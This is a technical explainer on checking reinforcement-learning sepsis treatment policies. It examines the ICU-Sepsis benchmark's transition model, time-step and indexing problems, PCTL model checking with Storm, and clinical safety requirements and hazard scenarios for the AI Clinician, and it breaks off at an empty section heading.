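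The random policy's doses are not fully random, so its score of 0.78, equal to the doctors', does not show that doctors do no better than chance. Whenever the policy picks an inadmissible dose, the model substitutes one chosen at random from those that doctors often gave in that state. Choudhary and colleagues also point out that trained physicians made relatively few poor decisions, so the model mostly contains reasonable treatments.

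Another possible reason is that the records contain little information about the effect of one dose compared with another. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models to predict changes in the severity of sepsis. In their preliminary results, adding the clinicians' actions did not significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that doctors' treatment may vary too little to have a measurable effect. Confounding could produce the same result. Either way, differences between two doses in a transition table may be weak evidence of what the doses do.

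The best policy's survival probability of 0.88 depends heavily on the threshold for how many recorded uses a dose needs before the model allows it. Lowering the threshold to six raises the best survival probability to 0.96, which Choudhary and colleagues consider unreasonably high. That 8-point rise is nearly as large as the 10-point gap between the clinician policy and the optimal policy at the higher threshold. They suspect that the optimal policy at the lower threshold chooses rare doses that happened to precede good outcomes. In a simple case where each use of a dose ends the stay and 77 per cent of patients survive, six patients given the dose would all survive about one time in five, but 21 would all survive only about four times in a thousand.

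To test this suspicion, they randomly made admissible actions inadmissible, 32 times for each policy, and recalculated survival. The variant's results varied more between repetitions than those for ICU-Sepsis, as one would expect if the variant's good results depend on a few transitions. The higher threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Finding the optimal policy by trial and error is hard even inside the model. Choudhary and colleagues ran five standard learning algorithms and averaged each one's results over 1,000 random starts. Final survival ranged from 0.79 to 0.86, and the algorithms needed between about 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients to settle, the larger number being more than 20 times the number of real patients in the data. This difficulty is useful in a benchmark because it separates better algorithms from worse ones.

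### Doses that doctors rarely or never gave

Many learning programs require every action to be available in every state, so ICU-Sepsis also accepts inadmissible doses. For these, it returns the plain average of the probabilities for the admissible doses in that state.

Suppose doctors often used two doses in state 212, the one counted above and another that added a little vasopressor. Suppose also that they gave the maximum vasopressor dose four times, and all four patients died.

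| Next state | Fluid only (40 uses) | Fluid and low vasopressor (25 uses) | Maximum vasopressor, in the records (4 uses) | Maximum vasopressor, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better state | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Worse state | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 |
| State 212 again | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Survival | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0775 |
| Death | 0.025 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.0725 |

The model assigns a 7 per cent chance of death to the dose that preceded death in all four cases, which is lower than its figure for a commonly used dose. Four cases would not prove that the dose was harmful, but the model would assign the same 7 per cent if doctors had avoided the dose entirely because they knew it was lethal.

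Choudhary and colleagues had good reasons for the rule. They considered sending patients who receive an inadmissible dose straight to the death state, but that would have invented outcomes that nobody observed. It would also have let learning programs show a large early improvement just by finding out which doses to avoid. In their view, the program never takes an inadmissible action, because the number it outputs for one is just another code for choosing a random admissible action.

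That interpretation works well for comparing algorithms, but it creates two problems for checking a policy's safety. An average lies between its highest and lowest components, so an inadmissible dose can never be the best or worst choice in the model. When a model checker computes the lowest survival that any policy could produce, the result covers bad combinations of doses that doctors often gave, but not the harm from a massive overdose.

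The other difficulty is with requirements about doses. Suppose a policy prescribes the maximum vasopressor dose in state 212, but the model's transition probabilities there describe what happens after two milder treatments. A program that records the policy's chosen action will report the maximum dose. An auditor could then find that patients survive well after that dose, even though no case supports the finding.

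ICU-Sepsis lists the admissible actions in each state, so an auditor can check whether a policy ever chooses an action outside that list before interpreting any probability. This check identifies treatments without enough evidence behind them, but it does not show whether those treatments would be dangerous.

Choudhary and colleagues warn against using ICU-Sepsis to draw conclusions that guide medical practice. The model leaves out many clinical considerations, including the need to change vasopressor doses gradually. They have not tested whether policies learned from it work in other settings, and treatment standards may have changed since doctors produced the data. They suggest that ICU-Sepsis could become the basis of a more medically accurate model.

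### Encoding the model for a checker

A model checker needs this table in a formal language. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) translated ICU-Sepsis into PRISM, a language for describing systems that change at random. COOL-MC is a research tool that connects trained policies to Storm, the model checker.

A PRISM model consists of variables and commands. Each command has a condition, the name of an action, and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. If *a10* stands for moderate fluid without vasopressor, and the invented better and worse states have the numbers 87 and 340, the count from state 212 becomes

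```
[a10] s=212 -> 0.45:(s'=87) + 0.30:(s'=340) + 0.15:(s'=212)
               + 0.075:(s'=714) + 0.025:(s'=713);
```

The single variable *s* holds the state's number, and *s'* is its value after the step. Several commands can share the condition *s=212*, one for each available dose, and the policy selects one. Labels name sets of states, such as "survived" for state 714, so that a requirement can refer to them.

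In this form the model has no fixed starting point, because patients arrive in different conditions. Gross added an initial state that leads to each clinical state as often as patients' records begin there. If 2 per cent of patients began in state 212, the initial state would lead there with probability 0.02. A probability computed from the initial state is therefore an average over incoming patients. The initial state brings the total to 717 states. Gross describes the other 716 as clinical conditions, but they include the three that end a stay.

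The state's number contains no information about blood pressure or lactate. Writing all 47 features into the model as separate variables produced files of several gigabytes, and the checkers ran out of memory before they had loaded the model. COOL-MC instead keeps the integer state numbers and uses an *observation function*, which looks up the 47 features of the cluster centre for a given number. The tool applies this function whenever a policy chooses a dose, an explanation method analyses that choice, or a state needs a clinical label.

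For example, a user can have COOL-MC attach the label "high SOFA" to every state whose SOFA value is in the top quarter. Without this label, Storm could compute the probability of survival but not the probability of surviving without severe organ failure at any point.

Each state's labels are based on its cluster's average values, so they can misdescribe individual patients. In the cluster with pressures of 58 and 72, the centre is 65, so a label for pressures below 65 would not apply to the state, even though half its patients have a pressure of 58. A proof that a policy never withholds treatment in low-pressure states would then be true of the model's states but would not cover those patients.

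Something similar applies to the policy. Gross trains a neural network that takes the 47 features as input, partly because such a network might generalise to patients outside the model. But the observation function gives the network only one list of features for each state. Checking the policy on the model therefore shows which dose it recommends for those lists, but not for real patients whose readings fall between them.

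### Measurements and doses from the same four hours

The four-hour blocks also obscure the order of events. A policy has to choose a dose from what doctors know at that moment. If a row combines a block's average measurements with the total dose given during that block, the averages include some measurements taken after treatment, which reflect its effect.

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 58 from noon until one o'clock, when doctors start a vasopressor. It averages 65 over the next hour and 72 over the two after that, so the average for the four-hour block is about 67. The row then shows a patient with an acceptable pressure receiving a vasopressor, although the doctors were treating a pressure of 58. A program that learns to imitate rows like this one will give the drug to patients whose pressure is acceptable. The estimated effect of the drug will also be wrong, because most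 of the improvement is already in the starting state and the next block shows little further change.

*Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) proposes a shift to correct this kind of misaligned indexing. In the example, the shift would pair the measurements from eight until noon with the dose from noon until four, so everything in the state would be known before treatment. However, each patient loses one usable step, and the state may be out of date by the time doctors act. A reading from half past eight would count as much as one from half past eleven.

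ICU-Sepsis appears to share the flaw. The AI Clinician defined treatment as the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose within each four-hour block, and Jeter and colleagues had already objected to those blocks because of this flaw. Choudhary and colleagues take their features from the AI Clinician's code. They then count moves from the state and action at time *t* to the state at *t* + 1 and describe no shift between measurements and doses, so the counts carry over any misalignment in the rows. The published definitions do not prove that the flaw is present, because the code could move the measurements by one block before the counting begins.

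One of the 47 features, *input_4hourly*, records the fluid a patient received over four hours. Gross describes it as the total from the previous four-hour block, which would make it a legitimate part of the patient's history. If it is instead the total for the current block, the state contains the dose that the policy is supposed to choose. Clustering would then partly group patients by the treatment they received, so each state would include fewer different doses and more doses would be inadmissible. It would also change the meaning of any finding that a policy relies on recent fluid.

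### The length of a time step

Doctors may change a vasopressor several times in one hour and then leave it alone for the rest of the night, so their decisions don't follow a four-hour schedule. The four-hour block became standard because later teams copied the AI Clinician. Choudhary and colleagues knew of proposals to improve on the four-hour block but kept it because it was familiar.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on MIMIC-III, keeping the rest of the procedure identical. A 72-hour record has 72 steps at 1 hour each and 9 steps at 8 hours each. The policies are hard to compare because the dose level assigned to a treatment can depend on the step size. A patient who gets 100 millilitres an hour receives 400 in a four-hour step, which is level 4 on the AI Clinician's grid, but each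 hourly amount would be level 3. Sun and Tang therefore developed ways to convert actions between step sizes before comparing the policies.

No step size was best in every set-up, but policies learned with steps of 1 or 2 hours performed best overall and were the most stable when training used a static estimate of the doctors' behaviour. This is a good reason not to treat four hours as a neutral default, but weaker evidence that shorter steps would help patients, because the scores come from off-policy evaluation. Shorter steps also lengthen the product of ratios that importance sampling depends on. Checking a policy with a shorter step would mean rebuilding the whole transition table, with new clusters and new counts.

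Shorter blocks still fit irregular decisions into a regular schedule, which is called temporal resampling. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested two hypotheses about how this affects a policy. The first was that resampled data misrepresent how the patient or system behaves, so a policy trained on them does worse in use. The second was that off-policy evaluation would not detect the worse performance, because it uses data resampled in the same way.

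Researchers cannot check this with hospital records, so the study used two simulated settings, where they can run the policy and compare its real performance with the estimate. In both settings, decisions come at irregular intervals. The first is LavaGap, a simple navigation task on a grid, and the second is a simulator of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

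The published version, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reports results that confirmed the concern. Policies trained on a regular schedule could be optimal for that schedule but adapt poorly when the intervals became unpredictable, and standard retrospective evaluation on similarly resampled data did not detect this weakness. The paper warns that such evaluations could justify a clinical trial too early and recommends methods that preserve the natural intervals between decisions.

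Neither simulator represents sepsis, so the size of the effect on dosing fluids and vasopressors is unknown. But model checking would miss the problem for the same reason that evaluation did. Storm computes its probabilities from a table in which every decision comes exactly four hours after the last. It can establish how a policy performs on that schedule, but not what happens when a nurse changes the dose after twenty minutes.

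## Model checking the whole treatment model

A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system and a property, which is a requirement written in formal logic, and computes whether the model satisfies the property. If events in the model have probabilities, it can also compute the probability that the property holds. Gross used the model checker Storm on the PRISM version of ICU-Sepsis to compute, for example, what share of the model's patients survive under the best possible policy and under the worst.

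Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, list three ways a check can end: the property holds, the model violates it, or the computer runs out of time or memory. If the checker has no bugs, either of the first two results is certain to be correct for the model.

According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), computer scientists developed these methods from the 1980s onwards to prove that randomised algorithms work. Engineers have since applied them to communication protocols, airbags and pacemakers, which people designed and know a good deal about. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that biological processes are often poorly understood, so checking a biological model partly tests the model itself. The same is true of ICU-Sepsis. Choudhary and colleagues distrusted their low-threshold variant because it produced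 an implausible 96 per cent survival rate.

### Writing a question in PCTL

Gross wrote his properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL property describes a kind of path, meaning the sequence of states that one patient passes through, and concerns the probability of such a path. Gross used two operators, written here in PRISM's notation:

- `F B` ("eventually B") is true of a path that reaches a state where B holds. For example, `F "survived"` is true of every patient who ends in the survival state.
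- `A U B` ("A until B") is true of a path that reaches a state where B holds, if A holds in every state before it. With an exclamation mark for "not", `!"high_sofa" U "survived"` describes a patient who survives without ever entering a state with a high SOFA score.

A patient can fail the "until" property by dying or by recovering after a period of high SOFA, so one minus the property's probability is not a death rate.

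The operator `P` stands for the probability that a path description holds. `P>=0.8 [ F "survived" ]` checks whether at least 80 per cent of patients survive, and `P=? [ F "survived" ]` computes the percentage. In an MDP the result depends on the policy, because the model does not fix the doses. `Pmax=?` gives the highest probability that any policy can achieve, and `Pmin=?` gives the lowest. These two values bound the result of every policy on that model, including policies that nobody has trained yet.

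### Computing the best and worst case

Gross introduces the method with a toy model. Patients start in state 0, where two actions are available:

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0 | state 1 (0.7) or survival (0.3) |
| 0 | a1 | state 1 (0.4) or death (0.6) |
| 1 | a0 | survival (0.8) or death (0.2) |

Let *V(s)* be the highest probability of reaching a target, here survival, from state *s*. Three rules determine it:

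- V(s) = 1 if *s* is a target state.
- V(s) = 0 if no policy can reach the target from *s*.
- Otherwise, V(s) = max over *a* of Σ p(s, a, s′) × V(s′).

The third rule resembles the earlier equation for a policy's value, but it has no discounting and uses the best action in each state instead of the policy's action. To find the lowest probability, the checker takes the minimum over actions and sets V(s) to 0 wherever some policy is certain to avoid the target. For an "until" property, it also sets V(s) to 0 in any non-target state where the condition before "until" fails.

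State 1 has only one action, so V(1) = 0.8. In state 0, the highest survival probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, from action a0, and the lowest is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, from a1.

Suppose state 1 has a high SOFA score. The highest probability of surviving without entering it is 0.3, which a0 achieves. The lowest probability of entering it is 0.4, which a1 achieves because 60 per cent of patients under a1 move directly to death, so the policy that best avoids organ failure also has the highest mortality.

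ICU-Sepsis has 713 states of living patients and 25 possible doses in each, so there are 25⁷¹³ policies that fix one dose per state, a number with 997 digits. The recursion finds the best one without listing them. It also covers policies that use a patient's history, because a policy based only on the current state can achieve the maximum for a property such as eventual survival, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. This follows from the Markov assumption, and where that assumption fails, a policy that uses the patient's history could do better.

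A model with hundreds of states has loops, because patients can return to a state they have left, so the checker can't work backwards from the end. It can instead use linear programming, policy iteration or value iteration. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports that most tools use value iteration because it scales best to large models. In value iteration, the checker starts with V = 1 in the target states and 0 everywhere else, applies the third rule to every state, and repeats until the values barely change.

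This stopping rule doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Suppose patients in some state stay there with probability 0.99, survive with probability 0.005 and die with probability 0.005. Half of them eventually survive, so the correct value is 0.5. Value iteration approaches 0.5 from below in smaller and smaller steps. A checker that stops when a step changes the value by less than 0.001 gives an answer of 0.40 after about 160 steps.

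The remedy is to compute an upper limit too. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) does this by tracking the probability that the outcome is still undecided. In the example, 20 per cent of patients are still in the state after 160 steps, so the true value must lie between 0.40 and 0.60, and the checker has to continue. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs the ordinary method first, guesses an upper limit, and uses further steps to confirm or reject the guess. The paper also notes that ordinary value iteration worked well in the vast majority of existing case studies.

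Storm's default precision is 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1 on a model of a children's board game, the computed chance of winning fell from 0.631 to 0.582. Patients in ICU-Sepsis leave the model after about ten steps on average, so this numerical error is probably negligible there. The transition probabilities, some of which are estimated from only about 20 cases, are a much larger source of error.

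### Giving the states clinical labels

COOL-MC attaches a label such as *high_sofa* by testing a user-written rule on each state's average readings. A property can combine labels. For example, `"high_sofa" & "high_lactate"` selects the states that carry both.

Gross labelled a state as having high SOFA or high lactate if its value was in the top quarter, and low blood pressure if its mean pressure was in the bottom quarter. The same rule works for any feature without a clinician having to choose a threshold. However, a quarter of the blood pressure values always count as low, however healthy the patients are. If the cut-off happened to be 70 mm Hg, the label would include patients whose pressure is above the guideline's target of 65.

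Gross describes high SOFA as severe organ failure, and high SOFA with low blood pressure as septic shock. The clinical definition of septic shock instead uses lactate and the need for vasopressors, so a state can fit Gross's description without meeting the clinical definition, or the reverse.

### The bounds for ICU-Sepsis

Gross computed these probabilities over all possible policies, averaged over patients as they arrive:

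| Quantity | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest survival | `Pmax=? [ F "survived" ]` | 0.8751 |
| Lowest survival | `Pmin=? [ F "survived" ]` | 0.633 |
| Highest survival without high SOFA | `Pmax=? [ !"high_sofa" U "survived" ]` | 0.4667 |
| Lowest survival without high SOFA | `Pmin=? [ !"high_sofa" U "survived" ]` | 0.2986 |
| Lowest chance of dying without high SOFA | `Pmin=? [ !"high_sofa" U "died" ]` | 0.0504 |
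| Lowest chance of high SOFA | `Pmin=? [ F "high_sofa" ]` | 0.4428 |
| Lowest chance of low blood pressure | `Pmin=? [ F "low_bp" ]` | 0.5274 |
| Highest chance of high SOFA with high lactate | `Pmax=? [ F ("high_sofa" & "high_lactate") ]` | 0.4145 |
| Lowest chance of high SOFA with high lactate | `Pmin=? [ F ("high_sofa" & "high_lactate") ]` | 0.2047 |
| Lowest chance of high SOFA with low blood pressure | `Pmin=? [ F ("high_sofa" & "low_bp") ]` | 0.1865 |
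| Lowest chance of dying without low blood pressure | `Pmin=? [ !"low_bp" U "died" ]` | 0.0532 |

The highest survival probability agrees with the 0.88 that Choudhary and colleagues had computed with their own code. This suggests that Gross translated the model correctly. Both calculations use the same transition probabilities, so the agreement is not further evidence about patients.

The policy with the highest survival rate saves 87.51 per cent of patients, but under any policy, at most 46.67 per cent survive without entering a high-SOFA state. So under the best policy, at least 40.84 per cent of all patients survive despite passing through a high-SOFA state. No policy in this model could meet a requirement that patients never enter such a state.

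### How much treatment matters

Gross concludes from the gap between 0.633 and 0.8751 that treatment decisions matter substantially. That is true inside the model, but part of the gap would appear even if all doses were equally good, because the maximum tends to come from doses that happened to precede good outcomes in the records and the minimum from doses that happened to precede bad ones.

To get an idea of the size of this effect, suppose that doctors make a single decision among ten doses, that each dose has 25 recorded uses, and that 77 per cent of patients survive whichever dose they get. By chance alone, the dose with the best record will show a survival rate of about 89 per cent on average, and the worst about 64 per cent. This spread is as wide as the one Gross found. The resemblance is partly luck, since ICU-Sepsis has many decisions per stay and most of its states are followed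 by other states. But a gap of this size can't by itself show that the doses have different effects.

Confounding can widen the gap further. If, among patients in the same state, doctors gave a higher vasopressor dose to those who looked worse, that dose will be associated with lower survival, and the search for the lowest survival will select it. Some of the gap between the clinician policy's 0.78 and the minimum of 0.633 may therefore reflect how sick certain patients were rather than the drug's effect.

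The minimum also understates how badly a policy could do, because ICU-Sepsis replaces each rarely used dose with an average of the common ones. A real program that gave everyone the maximum vasopressor dose could reduce survival to well below 63 per cent.

### What "unavoidable" means

Gross calls low blood pressure, organ dysfunction and septic shock "unavoidable" up to their minimum probabilities. For example, no policy can get the probability of high SOFA below 0.4428. The calculation proves this for the model, but "unavoidable" also suggests that the disease will take this course whatever doctors do, which the calculation doesn't establish.

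Some patients already have a high SOFA score when their record begins, so the property is true for them before the policy chooses any dose. Gross's figure doesn't separate these patients from those who get worse later. Treatment can affect whether a patient avoids high SOFA only if the patient arrives without it. The PCTL operator X ("next") refers to the state after one step. Because the model's artificial starting state leads directly to the patients' first recorded states, `P=? [ X "high_sofa" ]` would give the share who arrive with high SOFA. If that share were 30 per cent, at least 14.28 per cent of all patients would reach high SOFA later, which is about one in five of those who arrived without it.

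The SOFA score also depends partly on the treatment. In the old version, any patient on norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, receives 3 or 4 out of 4 points for circulation. A policy may therefore keep some patients out of the high-SOFA states just by withholding the drug, without improving their organ function.

Each row of the table can also belong to a different policy. In the toy model, the policy that best avoided high SOFA had the worst survival, and Gross's numbers contain a milder sign of the same problem. If every stay ends in survival or death, each patient survives without reaching high SOFA, dies without reaching it, or reaches it. Under the policy that lowers the chance of high SOFA to 0.4428, at most 0.4667 of patients survive without reaching it, so at least 1 − 0.4428 − 0.4667 = 0.0905 die without reaching it. Another policy lowers that share to 0.0504.

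This shows that the table doesn't describe a single policy that achieves all the favourable results at once. It doesn't prove that the policy with the least organ failure is bad, because deaths without high SOFA can become rarer either when more patients live or when more of them develop high SOFA before they die.

Volk and colleagues show how to examine such conflicts, again using the board game in which players must collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. They use Storm to extract the policy with the best chance of winning, then check its other properties. This policy collects all the cherries with probability 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a policy designed to collect cherries. Storm can also optimise one quantity subject to a limit on another. For sepsis, an auditor could ask for the lowest chance of high SOFA among policies with at least 85 per cent survival, which would exclude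 policies that avoid organ failure because patients die early.

### Why this model is small enough to check

The number of states in a model can grow exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state-space explosion. Describing patients by only 10 of the 47 features, with five levels each, would give 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Using all 47 features with just two levels each would give about 140 trillion.

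ICU-Sepsis avoids this problem because clustering reduces the patients to a few hundred types. Gross's version has only 112,821 transitions, and he ran his experiments on a laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a study of the Bluetooth protocol that used symbolic methods to check far larger models, with more than 10¹⁰ states. These methods store the repeated patterns in a model instead of listing every transition. Storm can represent the board game's 44,954 transitions with a diagram of 946 nodes. It can also merge states that behave identically, which shrinks the game by 95 per cent.

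Both techniques need regularity, such as a die that has the same probabilities on every turn or a protocol that follows the same rules for every message. In a sepsis model, each probability is estimated from a separate count of patients, so two states will rarely have the same probabilities, and these techniques would probably help little.

Even if the checker had unlimited memory, there would be too little data to estimate the model reliably. With 9.8 million states and 25 doses, the model would have about 244 million combinations of state and dose, but the patient records contain only 226,000 rows, or roughly one for every thousand combinations.

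## Writing clinical safety requirements that a program can check

A model checker can test a policy against a requirement only after someone has written the requirement precisely. A doctor would understand "Do not leave a patient with dangerously low blood pressure untreated," but before Storm can check it, someone has to decide which pressures are dangerously low, how little treatment counts as none, and how often, if ever, the policy may break the rule.

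### From hazards to requirements

Safety engineers derive such rules from a hazard analysis, in which they identify situations that can lead to harm (hazards), what could cause them, and what the system must do to prevent them. In sepsis dosing, one hazard is prolonged low blood pressure. A policy could cause it by recommending no treatment, so the requirement is that the policy never recommends this when blood pressure is below a stated value. Developers then gather evidence that the system meets the requirement and present it in a safety case. Habli and colleagues describe a safety case as a document containing an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment.

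Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a version of this process for systems with a learned component. Developers trace each requirement on that component back to a hazard of the whole system, then alternate between refining the requirements and adjusting the model until the evidence is good enough. They consider the whole system because the danger of a recommendation depends on who or what acts on it. A doctor may catch a bad dose that an automatic pump would deliver. The method in *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (Burden, Jia and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts with a model of the clinical workflow.

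In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Several of them had designed the AI Clinician, so this was not an independent audit. They covered only part of the method, leaving out data management and testing in hospitals.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

The policy controls two drugs and can give too much or too little of either. Starting from these possible errors, clinical experts defined four hazardous scenarios over several rounds. Two of them use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is. The team then counted how often the scenarios occurred in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III.

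| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Data points with this condition | Clinicians made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 ml an hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or below and CVP 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
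| D | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Fluid above 240 ml an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Clinicians appeared to mistreat more than half of their patients with very low blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues trained a further model to find out which patients were involved. In scenario A, these patients tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate, so doctors may have knowingly tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data, although the team had tried to exclude them. In scenario D, doctors were more likely to give large volumes of fluid when a patient was passing little urine, a common response that may be harmful.

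The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which had only 661 data points, the difference was not statistically significant. The test treated every decision as independent, but one patient contributes many similar decisions, so the reported p-values understate the uncertainty.

### A penalty is not a prohibition

The team then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward for every decision in the training data that matched a scenario. They found this number by trial and error.

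| Decision maker | Hazardous decisions | Share of all data points | Estimated value (median and interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 (−1.5 to 0.6) |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 (99.5 to 99.5) |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 (89.2 to 90) |

(The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total given here. Decisions that fit two scenarios could explain the gap, though so round a number may be a slip.)

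The retrained policy made 12 per cent fewer hazardous choices than clinicians, but it still made 18,929 of them. A penalty makes hazardous doses less attractive but does not forbid them. If the team kept the AI Clinician's original rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a 30-point penalty offsets a gain of 15 percentage points in survival. Ignoring discounting, the policy will therefore still choose a hazardous dose whenever the estimated gain is larger than that. With few recorded cases, an estimate can be wrong by that much by chance. A larger penalty would make such choices rarer, but the designers would still have to check whether any remained.

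The value estimates are a poor measure of how much performance was lost by making the policy safer. Festor and colleagues point out that the retrained policy should score lower because its reward includes penalties that the original's does not. The values are also hard to believe. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived and 0 that half of them died, but about 22.5 per cent of patients in the AI Clinician's data had died. The team did not estimate whether patients did better after decisions it had labelled safe.

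All three counts also come from situations that the clinicians' treatment had produced. A policy that treated patients itself would produce different ones. For example, keeping blood pressure up early on would lead to fewer cases of very low pressure, and giving too little fluid would lead to more. Counts over old records miss these effects. Model checking can capture them, to the extent that the model is accurate, because it follows patients through the states that the policy's own doses lead to.

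### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

None of the four scenarios covers the change from one dose to the next. Fluids act over hours, but the vasopressor norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can cause very high pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) therefore checked how abruptly a learned policy changed the vasopressor dose in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

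They trained a neural network by adapting the method of Raghu and colleagues, and tested it on the records of 2,160 patients. Each of the five vasopressor levels stood for its median dose, from 0 to 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The largest possible change was thus a jump between no drug and 0.786 in one step, in either direction. For each patient, they recorded whether this happened at any point:

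- Under the clinicians' actual treatment, it happened to 57 patients (2.6 per cent).
- Under the learned policy, it happened to 756 (35 per cent).
- Under a modified policy, it happened to 170 (7.9 per cent).

The modified policy's network received the change from the previous vasopressor dose as an extra input, since a policy can't avoid sudden changes without information about the previous dose. Training also penalised changes larger than 0.75. In off-policy evaluation, the modified policy still scored higher than the clinicians, though lower than the unmodified policy.

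As with the AI Clinician, the penalty left some of the behaviour in place. Going by the median doses, it also misses a rise from the second level (0.04) to the fifth (0.786), because that change of 0.746 is just under the limit. This jump is nearly as abrupt as the largest one, but it is not counted in the 7.9 per cent. Jia and colleagues do report that the changes became smaller overall.

### Limits on the patient's condition

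A requirement can also concern the patient's condition instead of the dose. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built simulators of individual sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, in which the patient's condition changes continuously and the policy may intervene at irregular times. They defined a safety cost that counts how many of three limits a patient breaks at a decision point:

- lactate at 4.0 millimoles per litre or above
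- blood oxygen saturation at 88 per cent or below
- a vasopressor dose at or above a fixed cap.

During training, a penalty on this cost grows while the average exceeds 0.1 per decision and shrinks when the average is lower. With 20 decisions over 96 hours, this threshold allows an average of two violations per patient. A policy would satisfy the constraint if it broke one limit twice for every patient, or if it broke one limit at all 20 decisions for one patient in ten and none for the rest.

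The second pattern may appear in the results of Wang and colleagues, who tested their policies on 70 patients not used to train the shared policies. Under one policy trained for the whole population, with decisions at fixed intervals, lactate was below 4.0 for an average of 89 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 29 points between patients. Because no patient can exceed 100 per cent, a spread this wide is possible only if most patients were safe nearly all the time and roughly a tenth were unsafe nearly all the time.

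The choice of lactate also has drawbacks. In the simplified physiology behind the simulators, vasopressors raise lactate and fluid lowers it, although a learned correction can change these effects. A policy may therefore meet the lactate limit because of an assumption that the designers built in. The sepsis version's six patient variables also don't include blood pressure, so it cannot be used to check a rule about untreated low blood pressure.

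The same group uses a stricter kind of requirement in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026). The probability that a patient stays within the safe region for the whole treatment period must be at least 1 − α, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. A patient who leaves the region once counts as a failure, even if they later return. PCTL can express such requirements directly.

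### One hazard as a PCTL property

Take scenario A, untreated low blood pressure. PCTL labels describe states, but the hazard combines a state with a dose. This is easy to handle once a policy gives one fixed dose in each state, because the state then determines the dose. (For a policy that chooses at random, the model needs an extra variable that records the choice.)

To create the label, an auditor first lists the states with an average MAP below 55, then keeps those in which the policy gives no vasopressor and almost no fluid. Suppose states 41, 97 and 388 have such a low pressure, and the policy withholds treatment in 41 and 388. The label and two possible requirements are

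```
label "untreated_low_bp" = s=41 | s=388;

P<=0.05 [ F "untreated_low_bp" ]
P<=0    [ F "untreated_low_bp" ]
```

The first requirement allows at most 5 per cent of patients ever to encounter the hazard. The second allows none, a prohibition that a penalty can't guarantee. If the policy fails either requirement, its designers can change the policy or add a shield that replaces the forbidden doses.

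The probability that a patient ever meets the hazard can be much higher than the share of decisions that are hazardous. Suppose every stay has 13 decisions, and 2.2 per cent of all decisions are hazardous, which is about the clinicians' rate for the four scenarios together. The share of patients affected depends on how those decisions are spread:

- If the same patients get a hazardous decision every time, 2.2 per cent of patients are affected.
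- If hazardous decisions occur independently, the share is 1 − 0.978¹³, or about 25 per cent.
- If no patient gets more than one, it is 13 × 2.2, or about 29 per cent.

Festor and colleagues counted decisions and Jia and colleagues counted patients, so their percentages are not comparable. A stay of 13 decisions has 12 dose changes. If each of the 35 per cent of patients with a maximal jump had only one, those jumps would make up about 3 per cent of all dose changes.

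The chance of ever meeting the hazard suits events that can do serious harm even once, such as a massive overdose. Low blood pressure does more damage the longer it lasts, so an auditor would also want the expected number of untreated blocks per stay. PRISM can compute this by giving each visit to a labelled state a reward of 1 and adding up the rewards. Dividing that total by the expected number of blocks gives the share of decisions.

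A rule against leaving low blood pressure untreated for two blocks in a row is harder to write in PCTL. The violation, "eventually untreated, and untreated again in the next block", is a property of a single path, and PCTL does not allow "next" inside "eventually" without another probability operator in between. The auditor can use a more expressive logic or add a counter of consecutive untreated blocks to the model.

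### Testing the translation

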